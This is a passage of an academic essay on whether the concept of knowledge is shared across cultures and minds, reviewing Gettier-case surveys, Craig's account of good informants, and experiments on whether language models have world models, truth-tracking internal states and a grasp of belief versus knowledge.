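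Of the 66 students with Western backgrounds, 74 per cent said that he only believes it, as most philosophers would. So did 43 per cent of the 23 students with East Asian backgrounds and 39 per cent of the 23 with South Asian backgrounds. These results suggested that the concept of knowledge philosophers had spent decades trying to define may not be shared by all cultures.

In every group, however, hardly anyone thought that a man who had a "special feeling" about a coin toss and called it correctly had known how the coin would land. Weinberg and his colleagues suggested that people everywhere might share some core ideas about knowledge, even if they disagree about Bob.

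Other researchers then failed to replicate the difference. Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey list three such attempts in *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*. In one, Kim and Yuan (2015) used the story about the car and found that 85 per cent of East Asian and 86 per cent of white participants denied that Bob knows.

The small samples of 2001 probably explain part of the difference. When 43 per cent of 23 people give an answer, the true figure for their group could be anywhere from about 26 to 63 per cent. But even 63 is well below 85, so something else presumably differed between the studies.

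Ernest Sosa suggested that readers from different backgrounds may fill in a story differently. Someone who assumes that Jill buys only American cars, and that Bob is aware of this, could reasonably say that Bob knows she drives an American car. Two readers could then disagree about Bob while having the same concept of knowledge.

A more basic limitation of these early surveys was that everyone answered in English, so the surveys couldn't show how people use the words that translate "know" in other languages.

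### Asking in Bengali, Japanese and Portuguese

*Gettier Across Cultures* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 521 people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States in their own languages. In one story, Paul can't reach his wife, Mary Jones, by phone and starts calling hospitals. One confirms that it has a patient of that name, and he rushes out to drive there. The patient is another Mary Jones, but Paul's wife has had a heart attack and is in a different hospital. Paul is therefore right that his wife is in hospital, though only by luck.

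The researchers asked whether the character knows, yes or no. They also asked participants to choose between "knows" and "feels like he knows, but doesn't actually know", because people sometimes say "know" when they only mean "feel sure".

The main analysis excluded anyone who misunderstood a story or thought that a character's belief was unjustified, since a Gettier case needs a justified belief. That reduced the sample to 245 people. On the contrastive question, between 64.9 and 94.6 per cent denied knowledge in the Gettier cases, depending on the country and the story. The four countries didn't differ significantly. The results were similar among all 409 people who had understood the stories, including those who thought a belief was unjustified.

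The plain question gave a different result in India, where over 60 per cent of the Bengali speakers said that the lucky characters knew. Machery and colleagues suspect that the Bengali verb *jáná* expresses two concepts, one close to "know" and the other close to "believe", and that the contrastive question brings out the first.

This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the answers. If answers to the contrastive question always override answers to the plain one, then no plain answer can count against a shared concept. The contrastive question might also introduce the distinction it is supposed to detect, by giving people a phrase for it. But it can't have this effect regardless of the story, because people chose that phrase far less often in an ordinary story about a man looking at a red table in good light.

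For a much larger study, *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, Machery, Stich and colleagues told the hospital story at 24 sites in 17 languages and analysed 2,230 people's answers. They admitted that their earlier conclusion may have been premature because it was based on four large industrial societies. This time the participants included 50 Nasa people, an indigenous group in Colombia, and about three-quarters of them denied that Paul knew.

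On the contrastive question, clear majorities, mostly between 70 and 90 per cent, denied knowledge at 23 of the 24 sites. The exception was a group of 21 Bedouins in Israel, only 19 of whom answered this question. Their answers didn't differ significantly from an even split, so the result isn't yet a counterexample, though it is a reason to survey more Bedouins.

The plain question again produced much less agreement. Most people in France, Italy, Lebanon and Iran said that Paul knew, while most in Britain, Brazil, China and South Korea said he didn't. At about half of the sites, neither answer had a clear majority. The researchers found no geographical or linguistic pattern in these differences.

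They did find differences between individuals, though not between men and women. The survey included three puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. The odds of denying that Paul knew were two to three times as high among people who solved all three as among people who solved none, even after the researchers adjusted for country and age. This seems likelier to be because some people think longer about the story than because they have a different concept of knowledge. If different answers meant different concepts, good and bad puzzle-solvers in the same town would have different concepts of knowledge too.

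### The influence of the story

The hospital story may be an unusually clear case. Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested three other stories on 4,724 people in 19 regions, after publishing their analysis plan. In one story, a man in the woods correctly identifies an animal, unaware that it is the only one of its species among many lookalikes. His situation is similar to that of Henry, who looks at the one real barn among façades. Each story also had a version in which luck played no part.

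The odds that people would credit a character with knowledge were 1.86 times as high without the luck as with it. About 43 per cent of participants denied knowledge even in the straightforward versions, and an odds ratio of 1.86 would raise that to only about 59 per cent in the lucky ones. The effect varied by story and was smallest for the one about the animal in the woods. So Hall and colleagues confirmed that luck makes a difference across many regions, but not that most people share philosophers' verdict on every lucky belief.

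The psychologists Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman had already found one reason for such differences. In one of their stories, Julie puts a container of yogurt in her fridge. A neighbour secretly swaps it for another container of yogurt, so her belief that there is yogurt in the fridge is still true. In a second version, what she put in the fridge wasn't really yogurt, and her belief becomes true only because of the swap. Starmans and Friedman called her evidence "authentic" in the first version and "apparent" in the second. Across stories of this kind, 67 per cent of people credited the character with knowledge when the evidence was authentic and 30 per cent when it was apparent.

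Gonnerman and colleagues repeated the comparison with about 200 American and Indian participants per story. They combined each person's answer with how confident the person was, giving a score from −7 (certain that the character only thinks she knows) to 7 (certain that she knows). The second story concerned a man who believes there is a coin from 1936 in his piggy bank. These were the average scores:

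| Story and evidence | Americans | Indians |
|---|---|---|
| Yogurt, authentic | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| Yogurt, apparent | −1.28 | −2.25 |
| Coin, authentic | −1.47 | −1.50 |
| Coin, apparent | −4.48 | −2.25 |

The type of evidence clearly mattered to both nationalities in the yogurt story, but only to the Americans in the coin story. In a third experiment it mattered more to the Indians. This inconsistency makes it hard to infer a national difference in concepts. Switching the story from yogurt to coins also moved the scores for authentic evidence by about five points, whereas the two nationalities never differed by more than 2.3 points on any score. However, everyone answered in English, and some of the Indians may have been living in the West, so the experiments could have missed a real difference.

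*Gettier Was Framed!* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2018) reports that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States were more willing to say that a character who was right by luck had knowledge if they had just read about someone whose justified belief was false. Perhaps a true belief looks better by comparison. This order effect is more of a problem for philosophers who treat their reaction to a single story as evidence of what knowledge is than for the idea of a shared concept, since people in all four countries seem to be swayed in the same way.

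### What a shared core would contain

Machery, Stich and their colleagues proposed an explanation for the agreement they found: all people have a *core folk epistemology*, an innate set of basic ideas about knowledge, comparable to the basic ideas about objects that psychologists call folk physics. On this hypothesis, every culture has a concept of a state that requires more than justified true belief, and most languages express it with the word translators render as "know".

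The hypothesis allows different cultures to have different concepts of knowledge, because each could add a different condition to justified true belief. One might require that no relevant evidence is misleading, and another that the method would have worked in similar situations. People in both cultures would deny that Paul knows his wife is in hospital, but they could disagree about the man in the woods. Machery and colleagues say that their results can't rule this out.

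The surveys also don't show that the core is innate. A concept of knowledge could be widespread because it is useful everywhere, as cooking is. People in every known society learn to cook because they have similar bodies and live among similar plants and animals, which made cooking worth discovering and passing on.

### Words for knowing

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka and her colleagues claim that every language has words for a few dozen concepts, and that these concepts can't be defined in simpler terms. KNOW and THINK are on their list, but BELIEVE is not. If they are right, all people have some concept of knowing, and it doesn't include the concept of belief. That fits the view of Phillips and colleagues that tracking knowledge is more basic than tracking belief.

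Even when a language has a word for "know", though, its speakers may judge cases differently, as the answers with *jáná* suggest. Japanese poses a further problem. The philosopher Masaharu Mizumoto, who also worked on the 24-site study, points out that it has two ordinary verbs for "know", *shitte-iru* and *wakatte-iru*. Roughly, the first suggests having acquired a piece of information, and the second having understood or realised something. A boy whose mother tells him yet again to do his homework will answer "I know!" with *wakatte-iru*.

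Many languages have two verbs for "know", but usually only one of them is used for facts. French, for example, normally uses *savoir* for facts and *connaître* for people and places. In Japanese, both verbs can take a fact as their object, but Mizumoto found that speakers don't always apply them to the same cases. The English question of whether someone "knows" a fact may therefore have two different answers in Japanese, depending on the verb.

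Wierzbicka could reply that only one of the verbs expresses the basic concept, and that the other adds something like understanding. This reply would save the universal claim but make it harder to test, because a linguist can always set aside the uses that don't fit. It also leaves open which concept philosophers have been analysing. They could have been studying a concept that English happens to express with a single word, while speakers of another language might have looked for two definitions.

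In reply to Phillips and colleagues, Bender and Gatewood make the stronger claim in *Knowledge is belief* that knowing and believing are parts of a gradient, and that culture influences where people draw lines on it. Most of what people claim to know, such as that astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, comes from others whom they simply trust. Bender and Gatewood consider nearly all of this to be belief that a community has agreed to treat as knowledge.

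The linguistic evidence concerns *evidentiality*. In as many as a quarter of the world's languages, grammar requires speakers to mark the source of what they say. Speakers of Junín Quechua, a language of Peru, use different markers for what they have seen, what they are guessing and what someone else has told them. The language has almost no vocabulary for thoughts and beliefs. Children who speak it learn to pass tests about false beliefs significantly later than tests about misleading appearances, such as a sponge that looks like a rock.

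The argument from trust is the weaker part of this. It shows that people could be wrong about the Moon landing, but most philosophers don't think knowledge requires certainty. A listener can come to know something, and not merely believe it, if someone who was in a position to know tells them the truth and they have good reason to believe it.

The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the evidence from grammar. Bender and Gatewood take it to show that English and French are a poor basis for claims about everyone, while Machery and colleagues list evidential markers as a likely component of the universal core. They disagree partly about what would count as sharing a concept. English speakers can mark a statement as hearsay with "apparently", as Quechua speakers do with grammar, but English lets them leave it out. Quechua grammar makes the source harder to ignore, but that doesn't show that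 English speakers lack the idea of a source. The children's results likewise suggest that culture affects when people start to reason easily about beliefs, without showing that some people never do.

### Craig's good informants

Whether or not the core is innate, there should be some reason why people everywhere find it useful. The philosopher Edward Craig offered one in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990). Instead of asking for a definition of knowledge, he asked what the concept is for, and imagined a simple community that didn't have it yet. His argument rests on a few modest premises:

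1. People need true answers to questions that they can't all settle for themselves.
2. Some people are better placed than others to be right about a given question.
3. Someone who needs an answer can't pick out the people who are right by comparing what they say with the truth, because that would require already having the answer.
4. There are signs that usually go with being right, such as having been at the scene.
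5. People recommend informants to others, whose purposes and risks may be different from their own.

Given the first four, the community will benefit from a way of marking good informants. The fifth is meant to turn that mark into something like our concept of knowledge. Suppose a villager recommends a guide to strangers who want to cross a river. She can't tell whether they will wade across in summer or take a loaded cart across after rain, so she should recommend only someone whose information is reliable enough for almost any purpose. The mark then no longer depends on one person's needs.

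This account explains why luck matters. In one of the stories from Machery and colleagues, Wanda reads the correct time from a station clock that stopped two days earlier. She has the right answer, but anyone who found out how she got it would ask somebody else next time. The account also explains the uneven survey results. A community needs to recognise witnesses and liars every day, but it hardly ever has to decide whether someone who sees the only real animal among lookalikes knows what it is, so speakers have little reason to settle on one usage for such cases.

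An obvious objection is that someone can know something without being a good informant. A spy may know the enemy's codes and lie about them to everyone. Craig replies, roughly, that people now use the concept of knowledge for more than its original purpose. Once they recommend informants for all sorts of purposes, they have reason to note who has the answer, even if someone else will have to get it out of him.

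Craig's account would lead us to expect a concept of knowledge in every human community, and Machery and colleagues call their findings broadly consistent with it. But the account predicts only that every community will have a concept for identifying good informants. Two different concepts could pick out the same informants in daily life and serve this purpose equally well, so Craig's argument gives no reason to expect communities to agree on every Gettier case.

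### Beings that can read each other's memories

None of the premises is about human biology, so the argument should apply to any beings that satisfy them. But Craig argued from the situation of human beings, so applying his premises to minds that can inspect or copy one another's memories extends his argument.

Suppose first that these beings can inspect each other's memories, but that doing so takes time. They still need answers, and some can still give better answers than others because they have been to different places. They also couldn't learn directly from inspection who is right. They would see that another being has stored "the bridge is open", and perhaps when it saw the bridge, but somebody may have closed the bridge since.

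Beings with readable memories would no longer need *informants*. Craig distinguished informants, who tell us things, from mere sources of information, such as a tree whose rings show its age. These beings could use one another as sources of information. Willingness to help wouldn't matter, and honesty would matter only if they could forge memories. The useful label would apply to a stored record rather than the being that holds it, and would mean something like "safe to copy".

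Beings whose records all carried a full history might not need a yes-or-no label. They could calculate how often records with that kind of history had proved correct, and act on that probability. But reading long histories takes time, and a being with a million records to choose from would have a reason to use a quick label. Our concept of knowledge may be partly a shortcut of this kind, for creatures who can't see how others formed their beliefs and rarely have time to ask.

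Now suppose that copying is instant and effortless, so the beings all share every memory. The second premise then fails, because nobody is better informed than anybody else and there is no point in asking who knows. The beings could still know plenty, but they wouldn't need the concept of knowledge to choose whom to ask.

They would have a different problem, because their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right. If a thousand beings copied one answer from an observer that answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90 per cent of the time, they would all agree, but there would still be a 10 per cent chance that they were all wrong. If three such observers looked independently and agreed, and the two answers had been equally likely beforehand, the chance that they were right would be about 99.9 per cent. The beings would have to track where each record came from to tell these situations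 apart. The concept they needed most might be closer to Quechua's markers for seeing and hearsay than to the English verb "know".

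## Language models: whether they know things and grasp what knowing is

Language models have something in common with those memory-sharing beings. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy everything it has learned, and nearly all of that came from things people wrote. Training doesn't label each fact with who reported it or how they found out. People still say that a model "knows" Paris is in France, which raises the question of whether the concept of knowledge applies to it. Whether the model has that concept is a separate question, since it might know a great deal of geography and still be unable to distinguish a user who knows something from one who only believes it.

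### Knowing as an ability

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks language models know things in a limited sense. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) granted the models "instrumental knowledge", which consists of certain abilities, and asked how it relates to the "worldly" knowledge that people have.

Paul returned to the question in January 2026. Her classification of knowers runs from *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, to people, but language models don't fit into it. They can answer questions that until recently only people could answer, but they seem to lack a *world model*, an internal representation of how things are arranged and affect one another. A knower can use a world model to work out what would happen if something changed.

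To adapt her example of Koraku-en, a Japanese garden, suppose a visitor has spent an afternoon walking there, while a language model has only been trained on descriptions of it. Both can say which path leads from the gate to the pond. If a fallen tree blocks that path, the visitor can picture the garden and find another way round. A model that has learned only which sentences about the garden tend to follow others may have no basis for working out a detour. But if its answers about the garden are consistently right, it seems wrong to say it knows nothing about the place.

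Paul keeps the traditional conditions of truth, belief and justification but adapts them for such a system. For a model that answers questions, they could come to something like this:

- *Truth.* The answer is true.
- *Belief.* The model is stably disposed to give that answer, so rewording the question doesn't change it.
- *Justification.* The training behind this disposition reliably produces true answers to questions of that kind.

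On this reading, instrumental knowledge is close to what reliabilists call knowledge, except that it involves a disposition to answer instead of a belief. It also has the problem raised by the case of Henry and the barn façades, because whether a model counts as reliable depends on which questions we group together.

In *LLMs don't know anything*, a 2024 reply, Goddu, Noë and Thompson reject even this limited kind of knowledge. They argue that a map doesn't know the way home, and that an LLM is likewise a tool people use for their own tasks. They also deny that prediction can lead to an understanding of causes. Someone who sees lights on a wall repeatedly turn green, yellow and then red can predict that green will follow red without knowing that a traffic light outside is producing the sequence, or what would change it. They add that psychologists already use the word "instrumental" differently,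 for learning what one's own actions bring about.

Being a tool doesn't rule out knowing things. A sheepdog does the shepherd's work, and it still knows where the sheep are. Goddu and colleagues could answer that the dog also has its own needs. But then they would have to explain why knowing requires having needs, since neither the traditional account of knowledge nor reliabilism mentions them.

Their point about causes was stronger in 2024 than it is now. To win the ARC-AGI-3 games, a system has to learn what its moves do, and GPT-6 Astra finished nearly all of them once it could keep its earlier reasoning. That looks like what psychologists call instrumental learning, even if Astra got the general ability from training on human text and similar puzzles.

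### Looking for a world model

Researchers can test the claim that language models lack world models. The best-known test uses Othello, a game in which players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each new disc flips the lines of opposing discs it traps. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network of the same type as GPT on 20 million games, which a program had generated by choosing legal moves at random. They gave it only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of about 0.01 per cent.

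To find out whether the network, now known as Othello-GPT, kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained a much smaller network, called a *probe*, to read the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's internal numbers. The probe was wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent when it read a network with random weights. Since a probe can find information that the network never uses, they then altered the internal numbers until the probe read one disc as the other colour. Othello-GPT began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have reached that position.

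These probes had to be fairly elaborate. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that simpler ones worked if they tested for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, with "mine" meaning the discs of whoever moves next. So the network represented the board, but it sorted the discs differently than people had first assumed.

A network can also do well without such an orderly record. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on directions from taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks gave valid directions nearly 100 per cent of the time, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by those directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have to pass over others. After the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, accuracy fell to 67 per cent. The visitor to the garden passes the same sort of test when she gets round the fallen tree.

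A year later Vafa and another group of colleagues reported a similar result for planets. Their network predicted orbits accurately, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity.

Paul's premise is therefore too general. Learning to predict a sequence can produce a world model, as it did for Othello, but good predictions don't guarantee one. These were also small networks trained for a single task. For full language models, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed in 2023 that a simple probe could read the approximate latitude and longitude of places from Llama 2's internal activations. This shows that the information is there, but not that Llama 2 could have used it to plan a detour.

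### A revised concept or a new subject

Paul had to change the conditions for knowledge before the concept applied to one more kind of mind. Someone who thinks knowledge is universal could still count instrumental knowledge as a success. But if we loosen the definition every time a new kind of mind fails to meet it, the claim that every capable mind knows things can never be false, and we learn nothing about minds from it.

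Revising a concept doesn't always replace it with a different one. Sloman pointed out that chemists kept the concept of water after they understood atoms. Whether a concept survives revision depends on how much of what people used to infer from it still follows. By this measure, instrumental knowledge lacks much of the old concept of knowledge. We expect a friend who knows the way to the station to cope with a closed road, but we can expect a network with instrumental knowledge of Manhattan only to get its next set of directions right, not to manage a detour.

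The case that language models know things is stronger on Craig's account. If the concept of knowledge is for picking out good informants, then a model that reliably answers some range of questions is the kind of thing it is meant to pick out. A user who asks the model about a drug's side effects is in the same position as Craig's villagers, who have to decide whether to rely on an answer before they can check it. Users also treat the model as an informant by asking it questions and getting replies in words, which counts against classing it as only what Craig called a source of information. The revised concept therefore keeps much of the old one's purpose but loses some of its implications.

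### Five definitions and a platypus

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, took existing definitions from philosophy and worked out what each would require of an LLM. They count a model as believing a statement if it gives the statement high confidence compared with the alternatives. They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, how far they agreed with each definition:

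| What knowledge is | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Something basic, with no further definition | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| True belief that comes from intellectual virtue, such as aiming at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that helps to make correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

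For the first definition, Fierro and colleagues require a model to believe the statement, everything that follows from it, and nothing that conflicts with it. They left the last two requirements out of the survey. They tested a small model, Llama 3 8B, on the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that platypuses lay eggs and mammals don't. Fierro and colleagues concluded that, on this definition, Llama 3 doesn't know that platypuses are mammals.

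The model does know by the second definition, because it could explain step by step which features of mammals a platypus has. It also knows by the fifth, because "mammals don't lay eggs" leads to correct predictions about nearly every mammal. So the same model, giving the same answers, knows by some definitions and not by others.

The negative verdict is doubtful, however. "Mammals don't lay eggs" is a generalisation that allows exceptions, like "birds fly", which nobody stops believing when they learn about penguins. Plenty of people who know that platypuses are mammals would give the same four answers. People also don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs, which is why mathematicians have to work out what follows from axioms they already accept. If the definition required people to believe all these consequences, they wouldn't know anything either.

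The strong rejection of the idea that knowledge is basic may also reveal little about Williamson's view. Fierro and colleagues take his view to mean that a model knows whatever is in its "knowledge bank" or, in the extreme version, whatever it outputs. But Williamson holds that only truths can be known, so a false output could never count as knowledge.

The survey also asked whether LLMs know things now. Among the philosophers, 11 per cent thought they do and 54 per cent thought they don't. Among the computer scientists, 34 per cent thought they do and 31 per cent thought they don't. When asked about LLMs in theory, 24 per cent of the philosophers and 55 per cent of the computer scientists thought they could know things. Only 22 per cent of the philosophers denied that anything non-human can know, so many of those who said LLMs don't know things now must have had a reason other than that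 LLMs aren't human.

The two groups also differed on whether knowledge should be defined separately for humans and non-humans. Among computer scientists, 44 per cent wanted separate definitions and 34 per cent wanted a single one. The philosophers were almost evenly split, with 33 per cent for separate definitions and 30 per cent for a single one. Anyone who favours separate definitions accepts something like Paul's approach, so they can't use the result as evidence that a single concept fits every mind.

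### Internal states that track truth

Most of these definitions require belief, and high confidence in an answer is only a weak form of belief, so researchers have looked inside models for states that behave more like beliefs. They give a model thousands of simple statements, half of them false, and train a probe to tell which are true from the model's internal numbers. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported in 2023 that such a probe did much better than chance, even on topics that were not in the probe's training data.

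Later that year Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that a very simple probe works in large enough models. It multiplies each internal number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and the total is high for true statements and low for false ones. When Marks and Tegmark changed the internal numbers to raise this total, the models began to treat false statements as true, so the models were using this internal state.

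But probes of this kind can fail on simple variations of a statement. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that some failed on statements containing the word "not". In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues traced these failures to a second pattern inside the models, which reverses when a statement is negated. Probes that account for this pattern can handle both affirmative and negative statements.

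A more serious worry is that the state may track something that usually goes with truth. In ordinary text, true statements are mostly ones that people accept, so a state that tracked whether people generally accept a statement would pass nearly every test. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that some methods that search for a consistent pattern, without being told which statements are true, have trouble with this distinction. When the text included the opinions of a character called Alice, one of these methods could pick out what Alice thought rather than what was true. Consistency couldn't rule this out, because Alice's opinions, like the truth, don't include both a statement and its denial.

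Testing whether a model's internal state tracks truth or common opinion requires statements that most people get wrong. If the state is the same for a popular myth as for true statements, it probably tracks what people say. But the model can also have learned the myth as a fact, just as people do, so a single failure doesn't show which explanation is right.

Even a state that does track truth may not be a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2024 that to count as a belief, a state should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. The experiment by Marks and Tegmark is good evidence of use. There is less evidence of coherence. If a person learns that a footballer has joined a club abroad, they also change their mind about which league he plays in. Roi Cohen and colleagues found that when researchers edit a single fact in a model's weights, related facts often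 stay the same. This may be because the editing methods are much cruder than learning, but it would be strange for a belief to change without affecting related beliefs.

How much this matters depends on how detailed a functionalist wants the description of belief to be. McCarthy accepted that thermostats have beliefs, so he would surely have accepted that these models do. A stricter functionalist could reasonably say that the models have something that functions partly as a belief, and does so better for simple facts about cities than for facts with many consequences.

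### Asking a machine to list what it knows

The mathematician Samuel Alexander wanted to study what an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could know without waiting for philosophers to agree on a definition of knowledge. In *Short-circuiting the definition of mathematical knowledge for an Artificial General Intelligence*, he proposed that an AGI knows a mathematical statement if it would eventually list the statement when given the command "Enumerate all the EA-sentences which you know." EA, or Epistemic Arithmetic, is a formal language for arithmetic with an extra symbol for "I know that". His AGI is an idealised machine that obeys every command, understands everyday English and can go on listing statements for ever.

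Alexander argues that the definition isn't circular, even though the word "know" appears in the command, because the machine's response depends only on how the *machine* understands the word. He compares this to a man who holds out a red card and a blue card, tells Alice to quickly choose the "blurple" one, and secretly defines "blurple" as whichever colour she picks. Alice has never heard this definition, so her choice can't depend on it.

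He considered using yes-or-no questions instead, but rejected them because of a result in the theory of computation. Suppose an AGI answers every question of the form "Do you know that this program eventually stops?", never claims to know anything false, and knows everything that follows from the usual axioms of arithmetic. If a program stops, those axioms are enough to prove it, so "yes" would mean that the program stops and "no" would mean that it never does. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can settle this for every program. An AGI that always answers truthfully must therefore fail to know some axiom, or fail to draw some single-step conclusion from things it knows. An endless list avoids this problem, because we can never conclude that a statement won't appear just because it hasn't appeared yet.

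That is a good reason for an idealised mathematician to prefer lists, but a weak one for people or language models, because both often fail to draw conclusions from what they know.

As Alexander wanted, the proposal turns questions about an AGI's knowledge into questions about its behaviour. For example, "whatever it knows is true" becomes "if told to list what it knows, it would list only truths". He allows that some AGIs might fail this test. But under his definition, those AGIs would know falsehoods, so the definition drops the requirement that knowledge be true, the part of the concept that seemed to carry over most easily to every mind. The list is closer to a record of what a machine *takes itself* to know.

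A list of what someone knows can also leave things out. Albert, the man in Radford's story who thought he was guessing, would not have listed the date of Elizabeth's death. Alexander proves that the machine's list matches the machine's own concept of knowledge, but the proof assumes that the machine carries out the command perfectly and so can't be mistaken about which things it knows.

The blurple example also shows why the definition can't tell us whether a machine has the concept of knowledge. Alice picks a card without having any concept of blurple, and a program could likewise print a list in response to the command without having a concept of knowledge. Alexander rules this out only by assuming that an AGI understands "know" as an ordinary speaker does. If a machine understood the word differently, we would get a different list and couldn't tell from the list that anything was wrong.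 Experiments are needed to find out whether actual models understand the word.

### Telling belief from fact

The largest set of experiments on this uses a test called KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation). In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) put each of 1,000 statements, half true and half false, into 13 kinds of question. Some ask whether the statement is true. Others ask what someone believes, as in "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true.

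The first round covered 15 models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. They correctly answered 80.7 per cent of questions about someone else's beliefs, but 54.4 per cent of questions about the user's. Suzgun and colleagues also found that the models had only a weak grasp of the fact that knowing something requires it to be true.

By November 2025 the team had tested 24 models and published the results in a journal. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises them. Models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, little better than the older models' 38.6 per cent. For a third person's beliefs, such as "Mary believes that…", the drop was 15.5 per cent in the older models and only 1.6 per cent in the newer ones.

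James Zou, who led the study, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). If he tells ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10 per cent of their brains, and then asks what fraction he believes they use, it explains that the idea is a myth instead of saying what he believes. He says models designed for reasoning had similar problems.

The results for Mary's beliefs count strongly against the idea that the model behaves this way because it has a concept of knowledge but no concept of belief. Such a model would be unable to attribute a false belief to a user, much as rhesus monkeys seem to expect nothing in particular of someone who is mistaken. But it should fail with Mary too.

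The wording of the question may be part of the trouble. People rarely say they believe something and then ask whether they believe it. If someone did, a listener might well take the question as a request to check the claim. Asking whether Mary believes it is less likely to cause this misunderstanding.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found direct evidence of such confusion. They tested ten models with publicly available weights on the 1,000 KaBLE statements, using 18 expressions in place of "believe". With "believe", the models were right 28 percentage points more often when the claim was true than when it was false. The gap grew to 49 points with "am certain" and 50 with "vaguely remember". With "seriously doubt", the models were right 14 points more often when the claim was false.

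They then had another model sort a sample of the written reasoning by type. In 42.9 per cent of cases, the model had mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, these models gave the right answer 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 75.8 per cent for the rest. That is only a correlation, so Nguyen and Salim added an instruction that either required fact-checking or forbade it. These are the percentages of right answers about false claims:

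| The user's words | No instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" (average) | 48.3 | 37.2 | 80.7 |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 62.0 |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0 | 36.0 | 81.5 |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 80.6 |

The models can usually represent a false belief, or a single instruction would hardly make this much difference. But they often answer whether the claim is true instead of answering the question about the user. In one model, Llama 3.1 8B, reducing the network's attention to the claim while it wrote its answer also raised its score on false claims from 59 to 71 per cent, with little loss when it had to say whether the claims were true. The same change had smaller, mixed or no effects in the other nine models.

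The result for "vaguely remember" may be only partly a failure, or not one at all. *Remember* is factive, at least on Williamson's view, so someone who says they vaguely remember something that never happened doesn't really remember it. Nguyen and Salim mark "no" as wrong in such cases, but a philosopher could defend that answer. The gap is largest for this verb, and it is also the one for which the truth of the claim arguably matters. Factivity can't explain the gap for "believe" or "suppose", which aren't factive.

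The strongest models may do better than any of these, since Nguyen and Salim tested no closed commercial systems. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests how well models can plan and act to produce beliefs in others. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 scored 24.8 percentage points higher than people, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't differ significantly from them. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have failed every task, which would mean GPT-5 scored about 80 per cent and people about 55. Producing a false belief in someone takes more than repeating what they have said they believe, so this success is hard to explain without some working concept of belief. It is less clear that success requires a concept of *knowledge*, as distinct from belief that happens to be true.

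### A copied concept

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with infants and apes, who can't explain what they mean. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk abstract, suggests using those psychologists' methods, along with methods for studying people with brain injuries. It adds that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. It suggests these patterns may reveal something about human concepts that earlier research overlooked and that is part of what we mean by "concept".

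The results for belief are odd by human standards. A model that can write a competent essay on Gettier may still answer "Do I believe that?" incorrectly. One explanation is that having a concept includes being able to use it however a question is worded, so the models have only part of the concept. Another is that they have the concept, but a strong habit of correcting mistakes interferes with their use of it. Researchers face much the same choice when explaining why three-year-olds fail false-belief tests. For the models in Nguyen and Salim's study, the effect of forbidding fact-checking favours the second explanation, though their scores under that instruction were still well short of perfect.

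Tests designed for animals are less reliable when researchers give them to language models, because a model may have read about the test. For example, it may have read the original paper on the experiment with the moving fruit and the moving container, along with several replies. Researchers can guard against this by inventing new stories with the same structure. If a model passes those as well, it has presumably learned something general about who knows what.

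But it learned this from human writing, in which people constantly say who knows something, who only thinks so and who has no idea. Even a story that never uses the word "know" shows the difference, because a character who saw the money go under the floorboards behaves differently from one who didn't. A network predicts the next word better if it picks up these distinctions. It may therefore have copied our concept of knowledge, whether or not a mind that started from scratch would arrive at it.

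Learning the concept of knowledge from people doesn't count against a language model having it. Children learn the word "know" from adults, and nobody thinks this stops them from having the concept. Learning from people also matters little to whether a model knows things, since people know most of their history and geography from what others have told them.

Finding the concept of knowledge in a language model is weak evidence that all capable minds converge on it, because the model may have copied it from human text. Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose it is equally likely that every capable mind arrives at the concept or that only minds like ours do. A model trained on human text might have a 95 per cent chance of having the concept in the first case and a 90 per cent chance in the second. Finding the concept in the model would then raise the probability that every capable mind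 arrives at it from 50 per cent to only about 51. If the corresponding chances for some unrelated creature were 60 and 10 per cent, finding the concept there would raise the probability to about 86 per cent.

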